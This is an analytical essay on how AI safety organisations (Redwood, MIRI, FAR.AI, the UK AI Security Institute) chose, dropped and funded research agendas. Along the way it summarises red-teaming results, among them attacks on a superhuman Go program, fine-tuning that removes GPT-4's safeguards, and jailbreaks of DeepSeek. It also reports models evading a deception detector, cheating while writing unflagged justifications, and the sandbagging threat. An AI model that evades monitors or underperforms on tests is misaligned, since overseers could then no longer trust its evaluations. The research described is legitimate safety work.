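Redwood started in 2021, and its first major project came from Paul Christiano, ARC's founder. The project used adversarial training, in which people search for inputs that make a model fail and then train the model on them. Redwood wanted to test whether this could make failures extremely rare, since a single failure of a very powerful system might be catastrophic.

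The researchers used physical injury in fiction as a harmless stand-in for catastrophe. One language model received three sentences of a story and generated a fourth. A second model, the classifier, estimated how likely the new sentence was to describe a character being injured. If the estimate was above a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and generated another. The original aim was a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never let an injury through.

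The researchers first trained the classifier on about 166,000 labelled extracts from fan fiction. They then added examples in three rounds to make it harder to fool. Contractors wrote 1,492 extracts that described an injury the classifier missed. GPT-3 paraphrased these to produce another 12,514. Finally, contractors added 4,904 by rewriting existing extracts with a tool that highlighted the words most important to the classifier and suggested replacements that would lower its estimate.

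In the NeurIPS 2022 version of *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues compared the classifier before and after the three rounds.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed in ordinary extracts, out of 2,447 | 2 | 2 |
| Average time for a contractor to fool it with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

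The new classifier took about twice as long to fool as the original but was no more reliable on ordinary text, mainly because the original was already very reliable. In the first version of the paper, from May 2022, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) reported that about 2.4 per cent of unfiltered sentences described an injury, and that filtering with the original classifier cut this to 0.003 per cent. The filter rejected any sentence to which it gave more than about a 0.2 per cent chance of describing an injury, and so threw out around a quarter of the harmless ones. Readers hardly noticed a difference in the quality of the text.

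With two failures before adversarial training and two after, the experiment also couldn't have detected a moderate improvement. To have a good chance of showing that training had halved the failure rate, researchers would need a sample large enough to expect about 45 failures from the original classifier. At 2 failures per 100,000 extracts, that is more than 2 million extracts, each labelled by hand at least twice. ARC's case for mechanistic estimates starts from the same problem, that rare behaviour is hard to measure by sampling.

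The classifiers' mistakes appeared to become less severe. A researcher rated ten successful attacks on each classifier without knowing which one they had fooled. The worst attack on the original classifier involved a character losing his only hand, while the worst on the final one merely implied that somebody's father had died. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge that contractors tended to submit borderline cases, and that Redwood's own researchers could find more blatant ones.

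One of these turned up after publication. A researcher using the tool took about 40 minutes to write a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier put the chance of injury at 0.1 per cent, low enough for the filter to accept the passage.

### Redwood's own verdict

In September 2022, Redwood said the project had fallen well short of its target and that its original announcement had been too positive. Its staff suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognize the contractors' style, so training had protected it from their attacks without making it more robust in general. An early informal test had also suggested that the rewriting tool made contractors ten times as productive. In the final paper's controlled comparison, the tool cut their average time from 20 minutes to 13, making them about 1.5 times as productive.

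The choice of task was another problem. A small classifier can miss an injury because it doesn't understand the sentence, and a bigger model would fix that without teaching anyone much about alignment. Redwood was more worried about systems that fail because they are capable, for example by breaking into the computers that monitor them. It would have preferred a task in which a weak model could hardly cause a catastrophe.

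Redwood thought its own mistakes could explain the result, so it did not treat the project as evidence that adversarial training doesn't work. For instance, it had updated the classifier only once while collecting attacks with the final tool, so contractors could keep repeating the same trick. Redwood said that correcting the original experiment would have meant more or less starting again, and that it would continue with simpler tasks whose answers a computer could check.

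A group of anonymous critics was harsher in the spring of 2023. They called the failure wholly unsurprising, because hundreds or thousands of researchers had spent almost a decade trying to defend models against such attacks with little success. On a standard image test, the best-defended model still classified fewer than half the images correctly after changes a person could barely see. Redwood had let attackers write anything, which is harder to defend against. The critics thought Redwood would have saved time and money by studying the literature longer and involving more experienced machine-learning researchers.

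Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who had advised Redwood and so wasn't a neutral observer, replied that one could tell this kind of story about any ambitious project that failed. People had advised him against many of his own most successful projects, and they would have seemed just as wise if those had failed. He thought the mistake was trying to defend against unrestricted attacks while also using a definition of failure that only people could apply, since each was hard on its own. The disagreement was narrower than it first looked, because the critics agreed that the problem was worth studying.

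### Interpretability, then control

Redwood had also taken up interpretability. Its researchers traced how a language model performs a particular grammatical task, and developed causal scrubbing, a way of testing explanations of a network. Researchers take a claim that certain internal signals don't matter for some behaviour, replace those signals with ones from other inputs, and check whether the behaviour persists. Redwood considered causal scrubbing its more important contribution. Redwood expanded quickly and at one point brought in 30 to 50 junior people for a temporary programme.

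By the spring of 2023, according to the same critics, Redwood was moving away from this work too and planned to pursue it for at most another six months. They said many of the temporary projects had failed for lack of supervision. Poor supervision might explain the disappointing projects, but it doesn't show that interpretability was the wrong bet, and Goodfire's investors have since backed it heavily.

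Redwood's reasons for the second change are harder to establish than its reasons for the first, because much of its research from the period was never published. Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt discuss the organization's history in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, but both are leaders of Redwood, so their account is not independent.

Redwood's researchers published their main early paper on control in December 2023, 19 months after the first version of the classifier paper. In the 2022 classifier project, they had let contractors submit sentences that the story generator would hardly ever write. The main reason, Ziegler and colleagues wrote, was that powerful misaligned systems might one day deliberately try to get around their filters. Control research starts from the same worry, so some of Redwood's experience in attacking its own safeguards was probably still useful.

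### What carried over and who lost out

| Agenda | First public sign of trouble | Decision to drop it | What the organization did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2017 directions | December 2019 | December 2020 | Searched for a plan, then turned to policy in 2023 |
| MIRI, agent foundations | January 2024 | June 2024 | Continued with policy |
| Redwood, adversarial training | May 2022 | Scaled back September 2022, mostly dropped by spring 2023 | Interpretability, already under way |
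| Redwood, interpretability | Spring 2023 or earlier | By spring 2023 | Control, with a first major paper in December 2023 |

Both organizations kept their reputation among people who were already worried about AI. Redwood had received just over $21 million by early 2023, including $20 million from Open Philanthropy, whose co-chief executive sat on Redwood's board. A third of the total paid for an office that Redwood ran for other groups. Open Philanthropy was also MIRI's largest donor in 2020. A donor who knows an organization's leaders well and shares their view of the danger can support them through a change of agenda. The anonymous critics worried that the same closeness could stop Open Philanthropy from judging Redwood's work objectively.

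Researchers lost more than the organizations did. By spring 2023, around ten people had left Redwood through several rounds of layoffs and ordinary departures, including two of the people behind causal scrubbing, and about ten researchers remained. At MIRI, some staff left in 2020 because their skills no longer fitted, and the entire agent foundations team left in 2024. People can take their knowledge with them, and Shlegeris had been a researcher at MIRI for two years before helping to run Redwood. But a specialist in an unusual kind of mathematics may find that very few employers want it.

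MIRI made its losses larger by withholding most of the results from its 2017 research directions. Outsiders could not continue the work or learn whether the theory or the execution was at fault. Redwood documented its classifier's failure much better. It published peer-reviewed figures and a list of its own mistakes, so another group could repeat the experiment with those mistakes corrected.

MIRI also had to rebuild its public platform when it returned to advocacy. A reader of its newsletter pointed out that MIRI used to own the Singularity Summit, an annual conference, and had sold it. The conference would have been valuable for MIRI's renewed advocacy.

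### Whether a single bet makes an organization fragile

MIRI and Redwood both stayed open after their first bets disappointed, so neither history supports the idea that an organization with a single bet will close if the bet fails. This is weak evidence because organizations that closed leave fewer accounts. MIRI and Redwood also had unusually patient donors. A group whose grant paid for one named project might have closed before finding another.

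MIRI is also an awkward test because it had a second research agenda when the first one failed. Agent foundations outlasted the 2017 directions by three and a half years, so having two agendas let some researchers stay longer. They eventually lost their jobs too, because MIRI's leaders gave the same reason for dropping both agendas, that the work was too slow for the time they thought was left. Both agendas needed decades, so having two offered little protection against the belief that AI might arrive within ten years. In a 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers, the median estimate for the arrival of artificial general intelligence was nine years away.

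These histories can also be read as favouring small organizations with one agenda, which may be able to change course completely because nobody inside has a rival programme to protect. Redwood is the better example. Even its critics praised its willingness to make major changes, and contrasted it with academic laboratories that had stuck with a mediocre agenda. MIRI's 2020 decision also fits, because Yudkowsky and Soares, who gave up the 2017 directions, were two of the three people whose ideas had started them.

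The events of 2024 fit this account less well. The agent foundations team had an interest in the outcome, and it left after months of deliberation. MIRI's leaders still got the change they wanted because they controlled the budget. The leaders of an organization with five agendas could close one in the same way. An organization's ability to change course seems to depend on whether its decision-makers are attached to the old work, and the founders of a small organization can be attached to their first idea too.

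Small organizations did not always change course quickly, either. Redwood was already working on interpretability when adversarial training disappointed it. MIRI took a year to reach a decision after becoming disappointed with its research, then more than two years to settle on a new programme, because its leaders thought poorly of nearly all the alternatives. Redwood could also see more clearly that it was failing, which explains part of the difference. It had set a measurable target, and one blatant description of an injury that got past its filter was enough to show that it had missed. MIRI had no comparable test for deconfusion and had not published a stopping rule. ARC's leaders hope to do better and to have a good chance of discovering a failure within a year.

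An organization that can change direction easily may also drop an agenda too early. Neither MIRI nor Redwood had refuted its bet when it moved on. Soares could not say whether the theory behind MIRI's 2017 directions was wrong, and Redwood did not think it had shown that adversarial training fails. A rival team defending the old work can be a nuisance, but it might also have made a good case for continuing another year.

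### One bet at a time

Redwood's history suggests that an organization can diversify without running several agendas at once. It can pursue one, find out whether it works, and then move everyone to the next.

A hypothetical organization has 12 researchers and three agendas, each of which needs 24 person-years of work before anyone can tell whether it is promising. If four people work on each agenda, the organization would get all three answers after six years. If all 12 work on one agenda at a time, it would get them after two, four and six years. Both approaches take the same total effort, but the second lets the organization stop as soon as an agenda succeeds and use what it has learned to choose the next one.

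Changing subject also reduces output, and research on scientists who switch fields has tried to measure by how much. Suppose each change loses half a year. The answers then come after 2, 4.5 and 7 years, so the sequence takes a year longer than running the agendas side by side. If dangerous AI arrives after five years, the sequential organization will still have two answers, while the parallel one will have three unfinished projects. This comparison assumes that 12 people make progress three times as fast as four, which is often false of theoretical work, and that the same people are good at all three subjects. Redwood's layoffs suggest that the second assumption is optimistic.

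Trying one bet after another protects an organization only if the later bets don't share the assumption that failed. Redwood did fairly well at this. Adversarial training depends on people finding a model's failures before it is deployed, interpretability depends on people understanding its internals, and control can be useful even if neither is possible. MIRI kept most of its assumptions when it moved from agent foundations to the 2017 directions, and its later move to policy dropped the assumption that there was enough time for theory.

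Redwood's three agendas are all still based on the concern that capable AI systems might deliberately work against people. Greenblatt puts the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at about 35 per cent, which is high enough to justify all three. But Shlegeris says in the same conversation that takeover does not far outweigh his other worries about the future. He also worries that a few people could use AI to seize power, or that humanity could stay in control and choose badly, and control research does little about either.

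## FAR.AI: a nonprofit that runs a portfolio

Redwood pursued its agendas more or less one after another, while FAR.AI set out to run several at once and assign more people based on early results. *Introducing the Fund for Alignment Research (We're hiring!)* (Gleave, 2022) announced an organization that would hire engineers and communication specialists to work with safety researchers at a variety of laboratories. Adam Gleave, now its chief executive, said soon afterwards that the organization had no research agenda "per se" and would support many agendas led by outsiders, putting more into those that worked.

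Gleave thought the field had a gap, because interpretability and training on human feedback had large teams while many other ideas depended on a single student or a group of two or three. FAR.AI therefore looks for agendas that are too big for an academic and too early or unprofitable for a company. *2023 Alignment Research Updates* (2023) describes the method as betting on a range of such agendas and scaling up the most successful. *What is FAR AI's research agenda?*, a third-party summary, adds that FAR.AI expects a few agendas to matter enormously and others to matter little, and intends to withdraw resources from those that don't work.

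This assumes that a small trial can show whether an agenda deserves a large one. That is reasonable for experiments that take a few months. Small trials would work badly for ARC's theory, which could look equally unpromising for years whether or not it was right. Managing a portfolio this way will probably favour subjects that give quick answers, and FAR.AI now says it emphasizes "tight empirical feedback loops".

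### Research, events and programmes

FAR.AI has three arms. One does research, another runs conferences and workshops, and the third, called programmes, consists of a grantmaking scheme and FAR.Labs, a shared office in Berkeley for people working on AI safety. *FAR.AI is a research & education non-profit* lists policy conferences in Brussels and Washington for 2027.

FAR.AI's arms have shared support staff more than researchers. *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023) reports 11.5 full-time-equivalent staff at the end of 2023, including five technical staff. Three operations staff supported the research, ran the office and organized the events, and a small communications team publicized the research. FAR.AI also let partner organizations use its computing cluster.

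Siviq, a website that republishes American nonprofits' tax filings, has the figures for 2024.

| Activity | Spending in 2024 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Research | $2.96 million | 34% |
| Events | $1.96 million | 23% |
| Grants to other researchers | $1.46 million | 17% |
| FAR.Labs | $1.14 million | 13% |
| Management | $1.09 million | 13% |

FAR.AI spent only about a third of the money on its own research. Its other activities help protect it if a research agenda fails, since people will still want workshops and desks. They also make research failure harder to notice, because FAR.AI could stay busy and useful for years even if none of its agendas worked.

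*FAR.AI is an AI security research and adoption non-profit* presents the arms as a single pipeline. FAR.AI's researchers develop an idea, and its events and grants draw other people into the subject. Its researchers then test the best results on models close to the most advanced, and FAR.AI tries to get developers and governments to use those results. Its work on deception fits this description fairly well. It published papers on lie detectors in 2025 and held a workshop on the subject for about 25 researchers in February 2026.

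Projects can also leave. The Safe AI Forum, which organizes meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, began under FAR.AI's legal umbrella and became independent in 2025, much as METR had separated from ARC.

### What became of the first agendas

In 2023 FAR.AI listed robustness, value alignment and model evaluation as its research categories. It divided model evaluation into interpretability and tests of a model's behaviour. The table compares that list with FAR.AI's research in 2026.

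| Line of work | In 2023 | By 2026 | What happened | Published reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Go programs, small language models | Security testing of commercial models | Enlarged and redirected | Attackers may find weaknesses before developers do |
| Value alignment | Learning what people want from their feedback | No longer a listed agenda | Apparently dropped | None apparent |
| Tests of behaviour | Inverse scaling, moral beliefs | Tests of persuasion and misuse | Absorbed into security testing | None apparent |
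| Interpretability | Several new methods, study of planning | Occasional papers, tools for detecting deception | Continued, partly absorbed | None apparent |
| Deception | Not listed | A main agenda | Started, then enlarged | A deceptive model can invalidate safety tests |
| Technical governance | Not listed | A new research team, announced in January | Started | Policymakers need ways to verify developers' claims |

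The reasons in the last column explain why a subject matters. They don't explain why FAR.AI preferred it to another.

Inverse scaling is the clearest example of a quick trial. Ian McKenzie and colleagues looked for tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones, since such problems would grow as AI improved. They found only a few, and other researchers then showed that performance on many of these tasks recovered once models were large enough. That was a good reason to move on, though FAR.AI doesn't seem to have cited it. McKenzie was later lead author of a 2025 paper on attacking chatbots' safeguards, so at least one researcher moved from a finished line of work to a growing one.

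Value alignment is more puzzling because it had produced encouraging results. One team fine-tuned a model to summarize text using only 100 samples of human feedback in ordinary language. Another used an image-captioning model to turn written instructions into rewards for a robot. FAR.AI may have stopped this work because it thought AI companies would do it anyway, or because the people leading it left.

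The chief executive's interests may also have mattered. According to *Adam Gleave*, his profile on FAR.AI's website, his research has moved from value learning and robustness to detecting hidden or deceptive behaviour. FAR.AI's portfolio has changed in much the same direction. Gleave may simply be following the evidence, but outsiders would see the same pattern if the agendas had never really competed.

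There is no public evidence that FAR.AI has expanded a promising agenda by taking resources from another. It has had little need to, because its spending rose from $2.8 million in 2023 to $8.6 million in 2024, so managers could add people to one agenda without taking them from the others. A shrinking budget would be a much better test of whether they can make that trade-off.

### A superhuman player with a blind spot

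FAR.AI's best-known research began with the question of whether future AI that greatly outperforms people would still have the odd vulnerabilities of today's models. Researchers could test this early in Go, because programs already played it better than any human.

Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It learned by playing repeatedly against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with weaker versions and moving to stronger ones as it improved. It could query KataGo's network about any position, which helped it predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's weights.

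The attacker won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it did not play Go well in any ordinary sense. It let KataGo form a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then surrounded the ring. KataGo did not recognize the danger until it was too late to save the ring. The strategy also worked against other leading programs and was simple enough for people to learn. According to *FAR.AI 2024 Year in Review* (2024), human amateurs can beat "superhuman" Go programs by exploiting a blind spot that people don't have.

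An obvious reply was that KataGo had never practised against this strategy. In 2024 FAR.AI's researchers tested three defences. They trained a new attacker against each defended program, because a real attacker would also adapt.

| Defence | Games won by the new attacker |
|---|---|
| Training on hand-made positions that contain such rings | 91% |
| Nine rounds of training against successive attackers | 81% |
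| Replacing the usual type of network with a vision transformer | 78% |

The defences gave some protection against known attacks, but none withstood the new ones. This bears on Redwood's early bet on adversarial training. Go has exact rules and undisputed results, unlike Redwood's task of spotting injuries in fiction, yet repeated adversarial training still left a large vulnerability. More training might fix it, so the experiment does not show that robustness is impossible.

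When a defence failed at FAR.AI, the researchers still had a successful attack to report, which makes this agenda unusually hard to judge. Breaking a system reveals a vulnerability, and failing to break it provides some evidence that it is safe. Both results are worth publishing, so neither would give managers much reason to end this line of research.

### From Go to chatbots

By November 2023 FAR.AI was extending the work to language models. Gleave, Niki Howe and others wanted to know how a model's size affects its resistance to attack, and whether they could calculate the computing power needed to find an input that fools it. They began with models trained to classify strings in simple artificial languages. FAR.AI compared this scientific side of the agenda to the stress calculations engineers make before building a bridge.

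The attacks on commercial models became more prominent. In December 2023, FAR.AI reported that customers could remove core safeguards from GPT-4 by training it further on as few as 15 harmful examples. A stronger version of this attack, published in October 2024, took researchers one day to devise and run. By that evening, GPT-4o was answering nearly any question they asked. They also tested 23 models from eight families and found that larger ones were more vulnerable to this kind of attack.

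In 2025 McKenzie and colleagues attacked systems that put several filters around a model so that one might catch what another missed. They got past the filters one at a time and succeeded in 71 per cent of tests on catastrophic risks, where conventional attacks had never succeeded. Like the Go experiments, the work tested whether a defence that stopped known attacks would also stop an attacker who had studied it.

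FAR.AI now applies similar methods to new models soon after their release. In May 2026 it reported that attackers with little skill got past the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Their success rates were 98 to 100 per cent in every area tested, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. These are FAR.AI's own figures, and they measure whether the safeguards failed, not how much the answers would help a criminal.

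The same report also showed that DeepSeek had not fixed a weakness already known from its previous model. This is a problem for this kind of work, which relies on developers to fix what testers find. FAR.AI has since started a public ranking of models' safeguards, partly to put pressure on developers who ignore such findings.

### Training against a lie detector

The deception agenda rests on a different assumption, that a model's internal activity reveals when it is lying or hiding what it can do. It also addresses whether training a model to satisfy a detector makes it honest or just teaches it to evade the detector, a question Goodfire's work left open.

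In an experiment published in February 2026, FAR.AI trained models on coding tasks and penalized them whenever a detector reading their activations flagged deception. Some models changed their internal representations so that the detector missed the deception. Others kept cheating but wrote justifications that the detector did not flag. Goodfire had reported no such evasion in its experiment on hallucinations, but FAR.AI's results show that Goodfire's finding does not generalize to every kind of dishonesty.

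A strong enough penalty for drifting away from the original model, combined with the penalty from the detector, suppressed both kinds of evasion. However, the drift penalty may also limit what a model can learn from training. A June 2026 study found that undetected deception fell as models got larger, provided that the detector's training examples covered the situations in which developers were using it. Developers may not be able to provide such examples for the unfamiliar lies of a future model.

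FAR.AI is multi-agenda by the test of shared assumptions, because its security testers could carry on if lie detectors turned out to be useless, and the detectors might still work if developers stopped listening to the testers. Both agendas do assume that we can learn something about much more capable models from experiments on present ones. FAR.AI tried to test that assumption directly with its Go research, but only in one game.

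### Who pays, and for what

In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), FAR.AI announced commitments it had received during 2025. The funders it named were Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the AI Safety Fund, which is supported by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The money would let FAR.AI grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year and pay for its governance team, at least 20 fellows a year and more events. FAR.AI said having several funders would help it survive changes in the funding environment.

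The funders contributed less equally than the announcement suggests. Longterm Wiki, a third-party database, lists a $29 million grant from Coefficient Giving in September 2025. Good Ventures' *FAR.AI — AI Field Building (2025)* records another $6.65 million in April, recommended by the same organization under its old name, Open Philanthropy. The two grants come to $35.65 million, so unless the total was well above $30 million, one donor supplied nearly all of it. FAR.AI could lose any of its other funders with little disruption, but the loss of Coefficient Giving could force it to close several agendas at once.

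Much of Coefficient Giving's support has also been for particular purposes. An early grant provided $425,800 for projects on misalignment in language models, and Open Philanthropy expected the researcher Ethan Perez to hire and supervise four engineers. FAR.AI probably could not have moved those engineers to its work on Go. The larger grants since then are listed below.

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
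|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | $2.16 million over three years | General support |
| April 2024 | $1.8 million over two years | Events and outreach |
| June 2024 | $12 million | Grants to other researchers |
| July 2024 | $680,000 | Independent projects mentored by Perez |
| April 2025 | $6.65 million over two years | Events and outreach |
| September 2025 | $29 million | Safety research and field-building |

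FAR.AI could freely spend only the general support, about 13 per cent of the 2024 total in the table. As a result, the share of its net assets restricted by donors rose from 21 per cent at the end of 2023 to 66 per cent a year later, or $14.8 million out of $22.5 million. Most of the restricted money was probably for grants to other people. If FAR.AI received the whole $12 million in 2024 and paid that year's $1.46 million in grants out of it, $10.5 million remained.

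These earmarks mainly restrict movement between the arms. If a small interpretability project made a breakthrough, FAR.AI couldn't use money meant for workshops to pay for a larger team. But it also had $7.7 million in unrestricted funds at the end of 2024, two and a half times that year's research spending. The $29 million grant has a broad title, and if its terms are equally broad, managers could move a good deal of money between research agendas. On this evidence, earmarks don't explain why one research agenda grew and another disappeared.

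Some commitments do apply to particular agendas. *Adam Gleave Named Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Early Career Fellow* describes support for specific projects on hidden flaws in models. In February 2026 the European Commission's AI Office chose FAR.AI to lead a consortium on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. FAR.AI has to supply descriptions of the threats, benchmarks and assessments of leading models. Even if its managers decided that another agenda was more important, they would still need people to finish this work. (The UK AI Security Institute faces a stronger version of the problem, since a government sets its whole mandate.)

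FAR.AI also tests models for the companies that make them. Under the policy in *We are committed to transparency*, no more than 10 per cent of its annual revenue may come from for-profit AI developers or charities acting on their behalf. FAR.AI says it has turned down contracts that restricted its right to publish. The cap is loose relative to research spending because total revenue includes money for events and grants. In 2024 it would have allowed about $2.4 million from developers, equal to four-fifths of FAR.AI's research spending. Its earned income from all sources that year was about $429,000, so companies were far from paying for most of the research.

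### Objections to the portfolio

The most practical objection to a portfolio is that it spreads people thinly. In 2023 FAR.AI had five technical staff for three categories of research, while Timaeus would later have eight staff for one theory. *What's New at FAR.AI* says that researchers' time limited how many agendas it could support. Outside collaborators help explain how FAR.AI produced 13 papers in about 17 months, but they don't necessarily stay with a subject for years. FAR.AI's main answer is to double its research staff. This will help only if managers don't add agendas at the same rate, and the announcement of the doubling also introduced a governance division.

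FAR.AI could also be criticized for not being known for any single result. That seems unfair to its Go work, which the *Financial Times* and *The Times* covered and which almost anyone can understand. But that discovery dates from FAR.AI's first year, and FAR.AI has not solved the problem it identified. Nothing it has done since is as closely associated with it as control is with Redwood. Some of its most useful findings may be secret, since confidentiality agreements often stop it from discussing tests of unreleased models. FAR.AI hopes for three to five major technical breakthroughs by 2028, but it hasn't said what would count as one or which agendas it would drop if none arrived, so the target can't be used to decide when to end an agenda.

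A deeper worry is that FAR.AI may choose the projects that are easiest to fund. Security testing has obvious customers, because AI companies want to find weaknesses before criminals do and governments want evidence for regulation. Value learning has no comparable buyer outside the companies that already do it. FAR.AI's safeguards on consulting protect what it can publish about a given model, but they don't affect which subjects attract money. Philanthropists could correct for this with unrestricted grants, which is one reason the small share of general support in 2024 matters.

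We would expect security testing to grow whether FAR.AI was choosing its most promising agenda or following the available funding. An account of why it gave up value learning when it did would help distinguish the two explanations, but FAR.AI does not seem to have published one.

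## The UK AI Security Institute: many agendas by public mandate

The UK AI Security Institute runs several research agendas because the British government wants advice on several dangers at once, whereas FAR.AI took on several by choice. The institute was set up in November 2023 and is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In mid-2026 it reported more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year, roughly ten times what FAR.AI spent in 2024. It also had priority use of public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion.

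The government's autumn Budget added £120 million for testing, research and technical standards. The announcement, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), gives no timeframe for the spending. If spread over three years, the money would raise the institute's annual budget by about 60 per cent, and if spent in one year, it would almost triple that budget.

The institute's senior staff also changed in 2026. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and some of the alignment researchers left for Resolution. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, had helped build the research programme. She stepped back for personal reasons at the end of September and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

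### Six risks under one roof

The institute published *Our Research Agenda* in May 2025, three months after changing its name (techUK, *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda*, 2025). The agenda names six areas of risk.

| Area | Examples of work done or planned |
|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | More than 80 automated tests, and simulated networks for AI agents to attack |
| Dual-use science | Not described in the public agenda |
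| Criminal misuse | Checking whether models help with requests such as how to hide embezzlement from auditors |
| Autonomous systems | Fifty tasks related to a model's ability to copy itself across the internet |
| Societal resilience | Tracking how far businesses and public services come to depend on AI |
| Human influence | A game in which people and AI players lie to each other and try to spot lies |

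Two more teams work on the tests themselves. One checks whether the statistics support the conclusions, including conclusions drawn by other organizations. The other tries to get the best possible performance out of each model, so that a low score doesn't just reflect poor prompting. The institute also studies remedies, including control, alignment and safeguards against misuse. It has an open call for experienced researchers whose ideas about the misbehaviour of future AI agents fit none of its existing workstreams.

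The institute's study of persuasion by chatbots passed peer review at the journal *Science*, and the machine-learning conference ICLR accepted AgentHarm, a set of tests in which leading models complied surprisingly often with malicious requests. But the institute keeps some of its methods and aims secret because they are sensitive, so outsiders have to take many of its results on trust.

### Why ministers need more than one method

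No single research method can answer all the questions a minister may ask about AI. If she has to decide this year whether hospitals should prepare for cyberattacks by AI agents, an institute that worked only on interpretability could tell her very little, even if its research was going well. Next month she may ask about biological weapons, or about chatbots that influence voters.

Ministers also need someone to judge the methods. In November 2026 the institute's two directors wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, about the growing risks (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They warned that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed the techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human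 control, calls for global action*. ARC or Goodfire could give a similar warning about other groups' techniques, but ministers would have reason to discount what either said about its own.

The institute sets priorities mainly by the severity of a risk, its relevance to national security, and how much the most advanced AI makes it worse. It also considers whether a government body is best placed to work on a solution. None of these criteria depends on a particular method. The agenda sets no conditions for ending work in any area, though the institute expects the list of risks to change as governments and security agencies revise their views.

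### A simulated attack in 32 steps

Many cyber tests measure whether a model can do one task, such as finding a flaw in a program. A real attacker has to do many things in the right order, so the institute planned "cyber ranges", imitation networks in which an AI agent must get from its first foothold to its final target. A full attack on one of them takes 32 steps, and in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 in 3 of its 10 attempts.

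Long sequences reveal differences that short tests can hide. If a model succeeded at each step 90 per cent of the time, and the steps were independent, it would complete the whole attack in only about 3 per cent of attempts. At 96 per cent per step, it would complete about 27 per cent. Two models might therefore look similar on single tasks and differ enormously in what an attacker could do with them. (The steps of a real attack aren't independent. An agent can often retry one that failed, and an early mistake can spoil several later ones.)

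Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7 and 65 per cent. That range is too wide to rank two similar models reliably, but the successes do show that an AI system could complete the attack, which is probably what ministers most needed to know. How much danger this implies for real companies depends on how closely the imitation network resembles theirs, including the people who defend it.

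The institute also measures how quickly such abilities spread. Anyone can download an open-weight model and strip out its safeguards, whereas a developer can restrict access to a closed one. In 2026 the institute found that two of the best open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Governments can use this gap to estimate roughly how long they have to prepare once a dangerous ability appears in a closed model.

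### Alignment research beside it

The institute's alignment researchers work on problems that take much longer to solve, such as debate and asymptotic guarantees. Proving that debate would work under stated conditions may take years, and a model's release deadline won't speed that up.

By the test of shared assumptions, the institute is clearly multi-agenda, because this research and the cyber tests don't depend on each other. If debate turned out not to work, the cyber team could carry on as before. If models became good enough to complete every range the institute could build, the ranges would no longer distinguish between them, but the alignment researchers would still have a problem to solve, and it would be more urgent.

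The two lines of work do share resources, since alignment experiments and cyber tests both need computing power and benefit from early access to leading models. The institute's engineers developed Inspect, a toolkit for running evaluations, and in June 2026 the institute released more of its testing software as an Engineering Playbook. An engineer who knows this software could presumably move from cyber to another kind of testing more easily than a theorist could move to a problem that required learning a new branch of mathematics. The institute doesn't seem to have published how often its staff make such moves.

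Some projects need several teams. The autonomous systems researchers planned to study with the cyber team whether an AI agent could break into a developer's computers and steal a model's weights. Research on persuasion can help estimate how well a model would trick an employee into giving away a password. The institute's teams therefore have reasons to share researchers, whereas FAR.AI's arms mostly shared support staff.

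Nearly all the institute's tests of dangerous abilities also rely on an assumption that could fail, which is that models show their real abilities when tested. A model that recognized a test and deliberately did badly, a behavior called sandbagging, could mislead the cyber, biology and persuasion teams at the same time. The agenda also mentions models that wait until a certain date before misbehaving and models that misbehave too rarely for testers to notice. ARC's mechanistic estimates are meant to solve the second of these problems.

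The institute studies ways to catch sandbagging, such as monitoring a model's written reasoning and training probes on its activations. If these methods worked, they would prevent a failure that would otherwise affect all the testing teams at once. An organization that only ran tests would have to rely on others to solve this problem.

### Sixty outside bets

In 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers. The UK government's grant notice, *The Alignment Project*, put the fund at £15 million. By February 2026 it had grown to about £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The AI Security Institute names Canadian and Australian government bodies, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and Schmidt Sciences among the other backers.

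The first round attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The AI Security Institute shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and the institute funded 60. Grants in 2025 ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and the institute could add computing credits and regular advice from its own alignment researchers.

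The first 60 grants probably totaled less than £27 million, because the government described that sum as the amount available through the fund and planned a second round. Griffin (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*, instead reports that the first round distributed the whole £27 million, which would make the average grant £450,000.

The grants cover mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science, among other fields. One went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for its "Scientist AI" project. Bengio also sits on the institute's advisory board. This evidence doesn't show that Timaeus or ARC received a grant, even though Timaeus works on SLT, which is part of learning theory.

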